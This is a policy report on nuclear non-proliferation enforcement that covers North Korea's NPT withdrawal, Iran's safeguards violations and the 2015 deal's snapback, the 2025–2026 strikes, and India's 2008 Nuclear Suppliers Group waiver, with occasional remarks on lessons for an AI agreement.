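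A confrontation was probably coming anyway, but a different one began in October 2002, when the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a programme to enrich uranium for weapons. The international consortium building the reactors suspended oil deliveries from December. North Korea responded by ending the freeze, cutting the agency's seals and disabling its cameras. On 27 December it ordered the inspectors out.

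The Agreed Framework froze North Korea's known plutonium plants for eight years, which neither the NPT nor the Security Council had managed to do. But the freeze did not reveal how much plutonium North Korea already had, and American officials believed that the enrichment work had continued during part of the freeze. North Korea had its own grievance, since the agreement aimed to finish the first new reactor in 2003 and workers poured its first concrete only in August 2002.

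### One day's notice

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT and that its withdrawal would take effect "automatically and immediately" the next day. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, North Korea argued that it had suspended its earlier notice on the last day of the three-month notice period, so only that day still had to pass.

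Article X(1) contains no provision for suspending a notice, let alone for reviving one ten years later. Bunn and Timerbaev, who had helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union, point out that North Korea's reasons for leaving had also changed. In 2003 it complained that President George W. Bush had included it in his "axis of evil" and was planning a pre-emptive strike. Neither complaint could have been in the 1993 notice, which North Korea was still relying on for its timing, since Bush did not take office until 2001.

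If the January announcement counts as a fresh notice, the three-month notice period ended on 10 April 2003. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, calls this the generally held view. But BASIC (2018), a disarmament think tank, notes that some NPT members said they would not recognise the withdrawal at all.

The dispute over North Korea's status predated the 2003 announcement. In a document held by the United Nations (1994), North Korea maintained that its safeguards agreement had been "as good as suspended" since 12 June 1993, and that it now admitted inspectors out of goodwill. The IAEA held that the agreement remained fully in force. For nearly ten years, the two sides worked together at Yongbyon without agreeing on whether North Korea had to let the inspectors in.

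According to the IAEA, neither the NPT's members, nor the three governments that hold its official documents (Russia, Britain and the United States), nor the Security Council has issued an agreed statement on whether North Korea's withdrawal is legitimate. The agency cannot decide the question because it is not a party to the NPT, and the treaty creates no body to decide it. Finke's claim that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate is therefore more definite than the record.

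The members may also have preferred not to decide. Accepting the withdrawal would have meant conceding that a state can break the treaty, leave, and be free of it, while rejecting it would have left them with a member openly building bombs and more pressure to act. AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026) reports that in May 2026, while the other states were holding an NPT review conference in New York, North Korea's UN envoy repeated that the treaty did not bind the country.

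### What the other states did

On 12 February 2003 the IAEA Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again. The Council met on 9 April, a day before the three-month notice period ended, and expressed "concern". According to the Acronym Institute, China and Russia blocked a formal statement that the United States and others wanted. China preferred negotiation and hosted talks that came to include both Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia. There was a case for negotiating, because talks had produced the 1994 freeze while Council resolutions had produced nothing. In September 2005 North Korea agreed in principle to abandon its nuclear programme in exchange for aid and security guarantees.

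North Korea reported its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. Five days later the UN Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that it return to the NPT. This was thirteen and a half years after the IAEA Board first found North Korea in non-compliance, about twice the 6.6-year limit in the first section's milder example of cheating. The comparison is rough, since North Korea also faced a threat of American attack in 1994 and spent eight of those years under the freeze. Still, the inspectors' speed in detecting a problem within two months could not make up for the Council's delay of more than a decade in imposing sanctions.

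The sanctions did not reverse the programme. In July 2007 inspectors confirmed that North Korea had shut down its main plutonium facilities under a new deal, but it broke down and the inspectors left for good in April 2009. The Council tightened the sanctions after further tests, and by the end of 2017 it had banned most of North Korea's main exports and capped its fuel imports. A panel of experts that the Council created in 2009 investigated how North Korea evaded these measures. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, and the panel stopped work at the end of April. The sanctions remain in force. Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, later set up their own monitoring team, which has no UN mandate.

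Estimates of the arsenal vary widely, partly because no inspector has been inside the plants since 2009.

- SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute, puts it at possibly around 60 assembled warheads, plus material for at least 30 more.
- Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current Director General, spoke in April 2026 of "a few dozen warheads", as reported in The Straits Times' *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity*.
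- South Korea's defence minister cited a range of 80 to 120 in August 2026. He attributed it to private research organisations and said that he could not officially confirm it, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea's Kim urges wider tactical nuclear weapons deployment on facility tour* (2026).

SIPRI's figure seems the best of these because it separates assembled warheads from material that could become warheads. The total is likely to rise. According to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026), Grossi told the Board on 18 November 2026 that since mid-September North Korea had built another extension to its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon. A week later North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, toured nuclear production sites and called his country's nuclear status inviolable.

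### Proposals to repair the exit clause

By 2005, several governments and expert groups had proposed ways to stop another state from breaking the treaty and then leaving it. Bunn and Rhinelander collect most of these proposals. The last column of the table below is a judgement about how each would have affected North Korea in 2003.

| Proposal | Main backers | Likely effect on North Korea |
|---|---|---|
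| A state stays liable for violations it committed as a member | France, Carnegie Endowment | A firmer legal basis for penalties, which the Council would still have had to vote for |
| A departing state returns nuclear goods it obtained from others as a member | France | Small, because it had obtained little |
| Nuclear equipment and know-how gained through membership stay under safeguards for good | Germany | Some, if anyone could trace the know-how |
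| A state in non-compliance may not leave | Germany | No legal exit |
| Notice triggers an automatic Security Council review | Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA | A debate, with no guarantee of a decision |
| Notice triggers an immediate inspection | A high-level UN panel | Little, unless the Council could make North Korea readmit inspectors |
| The Council declares in advance that leaving to make weapons threatens peace | Experts convened by Stanford and Princeton | One fewer thing for the Council to argue about |

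Requiring the return of equipment would have had little effect on North Korea, although it sounds like the fairest of these measures. Soviet nuclear assistance began in the 1950s, decades before North Korea joined the NPT. North Korea copied its plutonium reactor from a British one whose design was public, and it probably mined most of its uranium itself. The rule would matter more for a country that had bought its power stations and fuel plants abroad.

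Germany's ban on leaving while in non-compliance fits North Korea's case best. North Korea had been in non-compliance since 1993, so the ban would at least have made its legal status clear. But the ban would also give a government that expected an unfavourable finding a reason to leave before the Board voted.

Bunn and Rhinelander argue that the Security Council does not need any of this to act. The drafters borrowed most of Article X(1) from the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground, but added the requirement that a withdrawing state notify the Council and give its reasons. Brazil objected during the negotiations that the additions would limit the right to leave. The Soviet delegate agreed that they would, and justified them by the Council's responsibility for peace. On this reading, the Council may delay a withdrawal, attach conditions to it or forbid it. That seems right, but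 the Council's power to do so comes from the UN Charter and would exist without Article X(1). The clause adds three months' warning, which the Council had in both 1993 and 2003.

None of the proposals became a binding rule for all members, in large part because of the NPT's amendment rules. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, or 96 if there are 190, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every NPT member on the IAEA Board at the time. It then takes effect only for states that ratify it, so a government that wants to keep its exit open can decline to ratify.

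The parties could instead agree on an interpretation at a review conference, but review conferences work by consensus. Bunn and Rhinelander addressed their proposals to the 2005 conference, which ended without a substantive agreement. SIPRI notes that the May 2026 conference was the third in a row to close without a final document.

The Security Council came closest, in Resolution 1887 of September 2009. It promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It also encouraged exporters to include in their supply contracts a right to take back what they had supplied. But the Council did not adopt the resolution under the part of the Charter it uses to impose sanctions, and it specified no penalty. A permanent member could still veto any actual response.

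### Is the exit clause worth having?

One view is that an exit clause persuades more governments to sign, because they are wary of permanently giving up a weapon they might one day need. Finke, who recommends a similar clause for an AI agreement, adds that a state with no plausible way out is more likely to break the rules while staying in. The NPT's record gives this view some support. No member other than North Korea has used Article X(1) in more than fifty years. In May 1995, two years after North Korea's first notice of withdrawal, the parties made the treaty permanent and left the exit clause unchanged.

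This does not show that members would have refused to join without the clause. North Korea is poor evidence that they would have, because it joined under Soviet pressure and later claimed it had joined to remove the American nuclear threat.

The opposing view is that the withdrawal clause lets a state collect the benefits of membership and then leave. A member that has lawfully built enrichment or reprocessing plants can give three months' notice and then be free to use them for weapons. Leaving would also remove the main legal argument against its programme. The European Society of International Law's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* makes this point about Iran, which has also threatened to leave. The NPT's three-month notice period is short by the standards of other treaties. Finke reports that even a four-month period would rank at only the 28th percentile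 among 86 international agreements.

North Korea fits this description only in part. It received little foreign technology as a member, and it never got the light-water reactors. The oil came from a separate deal with the United States, although its NPT membership and its threat to withdraw were part of its leverage. Its main gain from membership was time, especially the six years it ran its reactor as a member without full inspections. It got those years because missing the deadline for accepting inspections carried no penalty, and it would have had them even without the right to withdraw under Article X(1).

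North Korea escaped inspection by expelling the inspectors, which it did two weeks before it announced its withdrawal. By then it had been in breach of its safeguards agreement for almost a decade. It could have done both without a right to leave, while still calling itself a member. A longer notice period would probably have changed little, because China's objections in 1993 and 2003 had nothing to do with lack of time.

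North Korea's withdrawal therefore gives little reason to drop the exit clause, but strong reason to bar states from using it while they are in breach. Germany's proposal would have done this with little burden on members in good standing. Enforcement is the harder problem, because somebody must still penalize the state whether or not it counts as a member.

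## Iran: violations found, and the dispute over what to do about them

The Security Council waited thirteen years before it imposed sanctions on North Korea. In Iran's case, governments have tried almost every available response: UN sanctions, a negotiated deal, the return of the sanctions despite Russian and Chinese opposition, and two bombing campaigns. Iran nevertheless remained a party to the NPT as of 5 December 2026, but by then inspectors had not seen its most highly enriched uranium for almost eighteen months.

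### Eighteen years of undeclared work

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building two secret nuclear sites: an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. A reactor that uses heavy water can run on natural uranium and is well suited to making plutonium. Iran had belonged to the NPT since 1970, and its safeguards agreement dated from 1974.

Building Natanz in secret was not clearly a violation. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the reporting rule that applied to Iran normally required a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. That allows a government to finish most of an enrichment plant before it tells anyone. A stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the design as soon as a government decides to build. Iran accepted the stricter rule in 2003, dropped it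 in 2007, applied it again under the 2015 deal and stopped on 23 February 2021. The IAEA maintains that modified Code 3.1 is a legal obligation for Iran. Iran relied on the older rule in 2009, when the United States, Britain and France exposed a second enrichment plant, dug into a mountain at Fordow.

The clear violations came to light in 2003. Iran had imported natural uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it, used some of it in undeclared enrichment tests, and separated a little plutonium. It acknowledged that its centrifuge programme was 18 years old. Iran refitted a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples there, but they still found particles of enriched uranium. The exiles had supplied an address, but much of the proof came from environmental sampling, which the IAEA had adopted after Iraq. Even so, an 18-year detection delay is nearly three times the longest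 tolerable delay in the first section's milder cheating example.

### From suspension to sanctions

Britain, France and Germany chose to negotiate. In October 2003 Iran agreed to suspend enrichment, and that December it signed an Additional Protocol and began applying it provisionally. The IAEA Board held back from a formal finding while the talks continued. On 24 September 2005, after Iran had restarted the chemical conversion of uranium, the step before enrichment, the Board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. In February 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 27 votes to 3, and Iran stopped applying the Protocol.

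The Council passed six resolutions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, and Russia and China voted for all of them. It demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment, and from December 2006 it imposed sanctions, first on nuclear and missile trade and later on arms and some banks. Iran kept installing centrifuges and had about 19,000 by 2013.

American and European sanctions on oil and banking did more damage, cutting Iran's crude exports by roughly half after 2012. An interim deal followed in November 2013 and a final one in July 2015. Supporters of sanctions credit the economic pressure for these deals, while others point out that the United States had also stopped insisting that Iran give up enrichment altogether. Both probably mattered, since Iran had long refused a ban on enrichment but also wanted its oil revenue back.

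### The 2015 deal in numbers

Iran made the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The European Union also took part. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the others lifted the sanctions they had imposed over it. The limits were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb once it decided to.

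| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Duration of limit | By June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 20% | 3.67% | 15 years | 60% |
| Enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years | 9,874.9 kg |
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, with 5,060 enriching | 10 years | No full count since 2021 |
| Breakout time | 2–3 months | At least 12 months | About 10 years | 1–2 weeks |

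The last breakout figure is a July 2024 estimate by Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State. The 300 kg limit is measured in uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, and equals about 203 kg of uranium. Iran's stock in June 2025 was therefore about 49 times the limit.

Uranium at each enrichment level is closer to weapon grade than its percentage suggests. A batch of natural uranium with 100 atoms of uranium-235 has about 14,000 atoms in total. To reach 3.67%, a plant must remove about 11,300 of the other atoms. Reaching 20% means removing about 2,200 more, and reaching 60% another 330. Reaching 90%, which is weapon grade, then means removing only 56 more.

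A rough calculation shows where the twelve months came from. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Starting from natural uranium, producing enough material for a bomb (25 kg of uranium-235, at 90% enrichment) takes about 5,400 units. Iran could have saved about 900 of these by using its permitted stock of enriched uranium, leaving 4,500. Its 5,060 permitted centrifuges were an old model that does a little less than one unit each per year, so they would have needed about a year.

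Starting from uranium enriched to 60%, the same bomb's worth takes only about 60 units, or roughly five days on the same machines. Rearranging the centrifuges would add time, and so would making the weapon, which breakout time does not include. The comparison still shows that by 2025 the stockpile mattered more than the number of centrifuges.

Inspectors gained more access in Iran than they had in any ordinary NPT member. Iran again applied the Additional Protocol provisionally, and the IAEA could monitor centrifuge workshops for 20 years and the supply of uranium ore concentrate for 25. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a commission of the deal's eight participants could overrule the refusal with five votes, so the Western members could prevail without Russia or China. The process could take up to 24 days.

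Critics thought 24 days gave Iran time to clean up a site. The Tehran workshop suggests that uranium is hard to scrub away even with more time. But the objection is stronger for computer modelling or tests with ordinary explosives, which need not leave any uranium behind.

### How snapback got around the veto

The deal also included snapback, a way to restore UN sanctions that a veto could not block. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal in 2015, ended the six earlier resolutions but allowed any state in the deal to notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another participant. If the Council did not then pass a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted, the old sanctions returned.

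Normally, a permanent member of the Security Council can protect a violator by vetoing sanctions. Under snapback, the Council would vote on whether to continue sanctions relief, so a permanent member that accused Iran of violating the deal could veto the relief. Britain or France could restore the sanctions alone, and so could the United States while it remained in the deal.

Snapback had three weaknesses. It restored all the UN sanctions or none, which made it too drastic for a small violation. It expired on 18 October 2025. And Iran had stated in the text of the deal that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its own commitments, in whole or in part.

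### The American exit and Iran's response

The United States left the nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. The next day Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, confirmed that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments. Iran had slightly exceeded the deal's limit on heavy water twice in 2016 and had corrected the excess each time.

By November 2018 Washington had restored its sanctions, including penalties for foreign companies that did business with Iran. The European governments stayed in the deal and created a payment channel to keep trade going, but it completed only one transaction. Iran kept within the main limits for another year and then moved away from them in announced steps:

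- In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level.
- In January 2020 it announced that it would no longer observe limits on its centrifuges.
- In January 2021 it resumed enriching to 20%.
- In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended inspectors' access to its centrifuge workshops.
- In April 2021 it began enriching to 60%.

In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. The attempt failed after thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected that the United States had lost this power, its most useful one under the deal, by leaving.

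### Who defected?

The United States had a case for leaving the deal. Its main limits would expire, and it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Israel had also obtained an Iranian archive of past weapons work, and in 2018 it identified a Tehran warehouse where inspectors later found uranium particles. So Iran's declarations were probably incomplete even while the IAEA was confirming that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. The agency had never reached the broader conclusion that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

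These are better arguments for pressing Iran about undeclared sites than for ending limits it was observing. The caps on enrichment and the stockpile would have run until about 2031. The United States defected, though openly, because for a year after its exit it benefited from Iran's restraint while withholding the sanctions relief it had promised.

Iran argues that its later steps were a lawful response, and it can point to the statement it had included in the deal's text. But UN sanctions stayed lifted until 2025, so Iran still had part of what the deal gave it. Its response was also well out of proportion to what it had lost. No other country without nuclear weapons has enriched uranium to 60%, and Iran had no pressing civilian need to do so. Reducing inspections put little pressure on Washington and left every other party knowing less about Iran's nuclear program.

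The United States was the first to defect from the 2015 deal, but Iran also had duties under its NPT safeguards agreement that did not depend on that deal. Iran had to explain the uranium traces at undeclared sites whatever the United States did about sanctions, and it was the first to defect from the safeguards.

### June 2025 and the return of UN sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's "many failures to uphold its obligations since 2019" over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance. According to the Hindustan Times' *UN nuclear watchdog board 'reports' Iran to the UN Security Council*, Western officials suspect the traces of undeclared material could be further evidence of a secret weapons programme that ran until 2003. Iran says its programme is entirely peaceful.

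On the day of the finding, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day but never went, because Israel began bombing Iran that day (Asharq Al-Awsat, *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان*). The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

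Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August. A resolution to continue the sanctions relief won only four votes in the Security Council, and the old sanctions returned at the end of September, three weeks before the power to restore them would have expired. Russia and China opposed their return and said it was invalid, but could not veto it.

Snapback therefore worked as its designers intended, but it did not bring Iran back within the limits. In Cairo on 9 September, Iran had agreed with the IAEA on procedures for inspecting all its declared sites, including the bombed ones, but by mid-November it had not begun to carry out the agreement. On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand information about the uranium, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*. Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same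 day.

### The 2026 war and the referral

Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, advising on how to verify a possible agreement. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The strikes also hit nuclear sites. Satellite pictures showed damage to the entrances at Natanz and to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's working nuclear power station. Intense fighting wound down in April without a settlement, and attacks flared up again in September.

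The Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September, in the vote of 23 to 3 described earlier. According to a UK government statement (2026), the Board had a statutory duty to report the finding but had repeatedly deferred doing so since June 2025 to give Iran time to change course. That purpose was reasonable, but Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites throughout that period.

The referral added little practical pressure. Snapback had already restored UN sanctions and could not be used again, and any new sanctions would face a Russian or Chinese veto. Gauquelin and Zappei report that Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility". It is easier to defend on the ground that a Board that ignores its own duties is in a weak position to insist that Iran fulfil its obligations.

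### What inspectors can no longer confirm

The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium is for 13 June 2025. Most of it was in the form of gas.

| Enrichment, up to | Uranium in gas form |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| 20% | 184.1 kg |
| 60% | 440.9 kg |

The agency had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% and estimated the rest. The total contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities. Grossi has therefore warned that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

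Since then the agency has been unable to confirm how much of this remains, where it is, or what form it is in. It cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has or whether Iran has stopped enriching. It does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes growing alarm about the plant. The agency's goal is to detect a diversion of unirradiated highly enriched uranium within one month, but by November 2026 it had gone 17 months without a check.

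Grossi reported in November that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", as quoted in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. This does not mean that Iran has moved or used the uranium. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the agency and Western powers think most of the uranium enriched to 60% survived the strikes. Diplomats believe that Iran stored much of it in tunnels at Isfahan, where satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic early in 2026.

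Iran blames the attacks for inspectors' lack of access. That is a good explanation for the bombed sites, which may be dangerous to enter, but a weaker one for the 13 declared facilities that, by the IAEA's count, the 2025 strikes did not hit. Inspectors returned to undamaged sites after those strikes, but their visits stopped when the 2026 war began. By November 2026, Iran had let them return only to Bushehr, even though the war had damaged a structure near the reactor there.

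### Did the bombing work better than inspection?

Inspection worked for Iran's declared programme. Inspectors confirmed that Iran was keeping to strict limits between 2016 and 2018, and before June 2025 their near-daily visits showed other governments precisely how far Iran had exceeded those limits. Inspection had mixed results with secret sites. Outsiders exposed Natanz and Fordow, but inspectors detected the uranium traces that led to the 2025 finding.

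Enforcement has a poorer record. UN sanctions did not make Iran suspend enrichment between 2006 and 2010, and its stockpile of enriched uranium grew enormously after the United States restored sanctions in 2018. The biggest verified reduction came from the 2015 deal, under which Iran gave up about 97% of its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief.

Unlike sanctions, the strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. Iranian officials have said that enrichment stopped as a result, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran's breakout time is therefore probably longer than the week or two of 2024. But the attackers lost track of the uranium enriched to 60%, the material that mattered most, and nobody outside Iran can calculate the breakout time without knowing how much of it survived and how many centrifuges still work. A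 few hundred centrifuges in an unknown building could enrich that uranium to weapons grade within months.

The strikes may also make inspection harder to restore. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military action. Attacks followed IAEA findings in 2025 and 2026, though the timing alone does not show that the findings caused them. In November 2026, after Washington offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, Grossi assured Iran that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. Any inspectorate, including one for AI, would have to persuade governments that the information they declare will not be used to choose targets for attack.

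### Did membership fail Iran?

Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, told a conference in Doha on 5 December 2026 that NPT membership had not protected Iran's nuclear programme. He said staying in the treaty and accepting exhaustive inspections had done Iran no good, as ABC Color's *Araqchí afirma que "existe un debate" en Irán* (2026) reports.

The NPT gives members a right to peaceful nuclear technology but doesn't promise them protection from attack. The general ban on using force comes from the UN Charter. Iran's complaint is still serious. The IAEA's General Conference has declared that armed attacks on nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" violate the Charter, and Grossi repeated this on the first day of the 2025 bombing. The attackers were the United States, a nuclear-weapon state that had helped write the NPT, and Israel, which had never joined it. They could argue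 that the declaration didn't cover Iran's sites only by disputing that the sites were peaceful.

The Western reply is that Iran's violations came first, and the chronology supports this. The Board made its finding the day before the first strike, and Al-Monitor notes that it concerned uranium traces the agency had already spent years investigating. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that, after the September referral, an Iranian spokesman attributed the alleged non-compliance to the American and Israeli attacks. That explanation fits much of Iran's refusal to grant access since the attacks, but not the earlier finding.

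Knowing who broke the rules first does not settle whether the bombing was justified. The NPT and the IAEA Statute provide for reporting a violation to the Security Council, and neither authorises individual members to attack. The attacks also do not cancel Iran's duties. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, while Iran claims that it need not accept full monitoring under threat of attack. A gradual return of inspectors, starting with the undamaged sites, would test Iran's argument at little risk to either side, and Grossi has urged something similar.

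Other governments may conclude that a bomb protects a country from attack, since the United States attacked Iran, which had none, and has not attacked North Korea since it built one. But this comparison leaves out that North Korean artillery could reach Seoul long before the North's first nuclear test, and that Iran would be exposed to attack during the months between leaving the treaty and having a usable weapon.

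### Still a party, with exit bills waiting

Members of Iran's parliament have repeatedly proposed withdrawing from the NPT during the war. A bill submitted in March 2026 proposed leaving the treaty, repealing the law on Iran's commitments under the 2015 deal, and supporting a new nuclear pact with friendly countries, according to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026). Parliament was not meeting at the time. After the September referral, the deputy speaker announced that parliament would consider an exit proposal, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026).

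In late November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security committee, said that several bills to leave the treaty were ready and that members would urgently pass one if the country's leaders decided to withdraw (Vesti.bg, *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО*, 2026). His statement makes clear that the decision is the leadership's. Even after passing a law, Iran would have to give the three months' notice that Article X(1) requires before its membership ended.

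Araghchi said on 5 December that Iran was not considering withdrawal, though he called it legitimate to ask whether Iran should change its nuclear doctrine, which rejects nuclear weapons. Two weeks earlier he had acknowledged that Russia and China oppose such a change, according to Naharnet's *Iran says allies China, Russia oppose change in nuclear doctrine* (2026). Their opposition gives Iran a strong reason to stay in the NPT, because those two governments protect it from new UN sanctions.

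Iran also benefits from threatening to leave without actually leaving. Other governments have to weigh the threat whenever they consider more pressure, and Iran keeps its standing as a treaty member with a grievance. If Iran gave notice now, other governments would have three months to respond, but they would start without knowing where the uranium is.

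## States outside the NPT, and nuclear-armed states inside it

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so unlike Iran they have no membership to give up. All three built nuclear weapons without breaking the treaty, and in 2008 the main exporters of nuclear goods agreed to trade with India anyway. Many NPT members also accuse the five recognised nuclear-weapon states of defecting without leaving the treaty, by keeping their weapons while the other members go without.

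### Three arsenals and no breach

Israel got its reactor from France in the late 1950s, before the NPT existed, and probably had its first weapons by 1967, though it has never confirmed having any. India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada supplied. Pakistan began its programme in the early 1970s with Chinese help and centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from a Dutch enrichment firm. It tested in May 1998, about two weeks after India tested again.

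Most of the governments that helped them did not violate the treaty either. France and China joined the NPT only in 1992, so Article I's ban on such help did not bind them before then.

India arguably broke a different promise, its assurance to Canada that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. India called the 1974 explosion peaceful, but a "peaceful" nuclear explosive works the same way as a bomb, which is why the NPT forbids non-nuclear-weapon states from making either.

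None of the three had exploded a nuclear device by the NPT's 1967 cut-off, so they cannot join as nuclear-weapon states and would have to disarm to join. Many governments resented this two-tier arrangement. Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* reports that Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed". But Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, so a hold-out's objections need not be permanent.

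### From India's test to the Nuclear Suppliers Group

India had made its explosive with equipment sold for research. Exporters learned from this that they could arm a non-member by accident despite the NPT. Seven of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and published common export rules in 1978. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), in effect a cartel that restricts sales for security rather than profit. The NSG is the closest nuclear precedent for export controls on AI chips.

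The group has no treaty. Its members decide by consensus, and each government applies the guidelines through its own export laws. At first the guidelines required safeguards only on the exported goods, so a buyer could run an inspected power station next to an uninspected weapons plant. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the group began requiring comprehensive safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear material.

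That rule penalized states that stayed outside the NPT, which the treaty itself could not do. India had no legal duty to accept inspectors at all its nuclear sites, but refusing them now meant losing access to foreign reactors and uranium.

### The 2008 exemption

The United States wanted closer ties with India and asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to waive the rule. According to the group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008), the members discussed an American draft in Vienna on 4–6 September and adopted it by consensus. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, says the group had 45 members at the time and accuses the United States of strong-arming six governments that had objected.

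The waiver text circulated by the Nuclear Suppliers Group lists some of what India undertook in return: adherence to the group's export guidelines, a voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests, and readiness to work towards a treaty ending the production of material for bombs. India also put its civilian plants under safeguards, but it decided which plants were civilian and left out eight of its 22 power reactors.

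The waiver does not specify what happens if India tests again. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) notes that the waiver leaves room for "national positions", so each supplier could decide whether to stop trading.

WILPF argues that the waiver violated the NPT. The treaty's wording makes this doubtful, since Article III requires safeguards on what a supplier exports, and India accepted those. But when the parties made the NPT permanent in 1995, they also agreed that new supply contracts should require comprehensive safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and India offered neither. Critics also raised the practical objection that importing uranium for its power stations would let India save its own for bombs.

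### What the exemption taught other states

Manmohan Singh, then India's prime minister, welcomed the decision as the end of India's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream". The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called it a "nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions".

Access to nuclear trade was one of the main rewards for giving up the bomb. Japan, Brazil and South Africa had all accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities, but India got much the same access while keeping its weapons and its uninspected plants. Critics worry that a government deciding whether to stay out of a future agreement could reasonably conclude that the penalties might not last.

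India waited 34 years after its first test for the waiver, and got it because it was a huge market that Washington saw as a counterweight to China. Pakistan asked the United States for a similar deal and did not get one, although China kept selling it reactors. No member has left the NPT and cited the Indian exemption as its reason, so the prediction of disaster looks overstated so far. Most governments probably learned that a large and useful country can eventually negotiate its way out of a penalty. That is unfair to the members that kept the rules, but it is hard for a small state to imitate.

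### Do the five nuclear-weapon states defect from Article VI?

Article VI obliges every party "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. It sets no targets for cutting arsenals.

The complaint that the treaty's five nuclear-armed members do too little to disarm is nearly as old as the treaty. *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes early complaints by non-nuclear-weapon states that the treaty was applied one-sidedly. The United States and the Soviet Union responded by pointing to their first agreements limiting strategic weapons.

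Their successors can point to much more disarmament. The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. SIPRI's count for January 2025, quoted in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), was 12,241, about 83% fewer. The United States and Russia made nearly all of the cuts, some under treaties and some on their own, and they still own about 90% of the remaining warheads.

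The trend since then supports the accusers. All five states are modernising their arsenals. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years. Britain raised its warhead ceiling from 225 to 260 in 2021. SIPRI estimated that China had at least 600 warheads in early 2025 and was adding about 100 a year.

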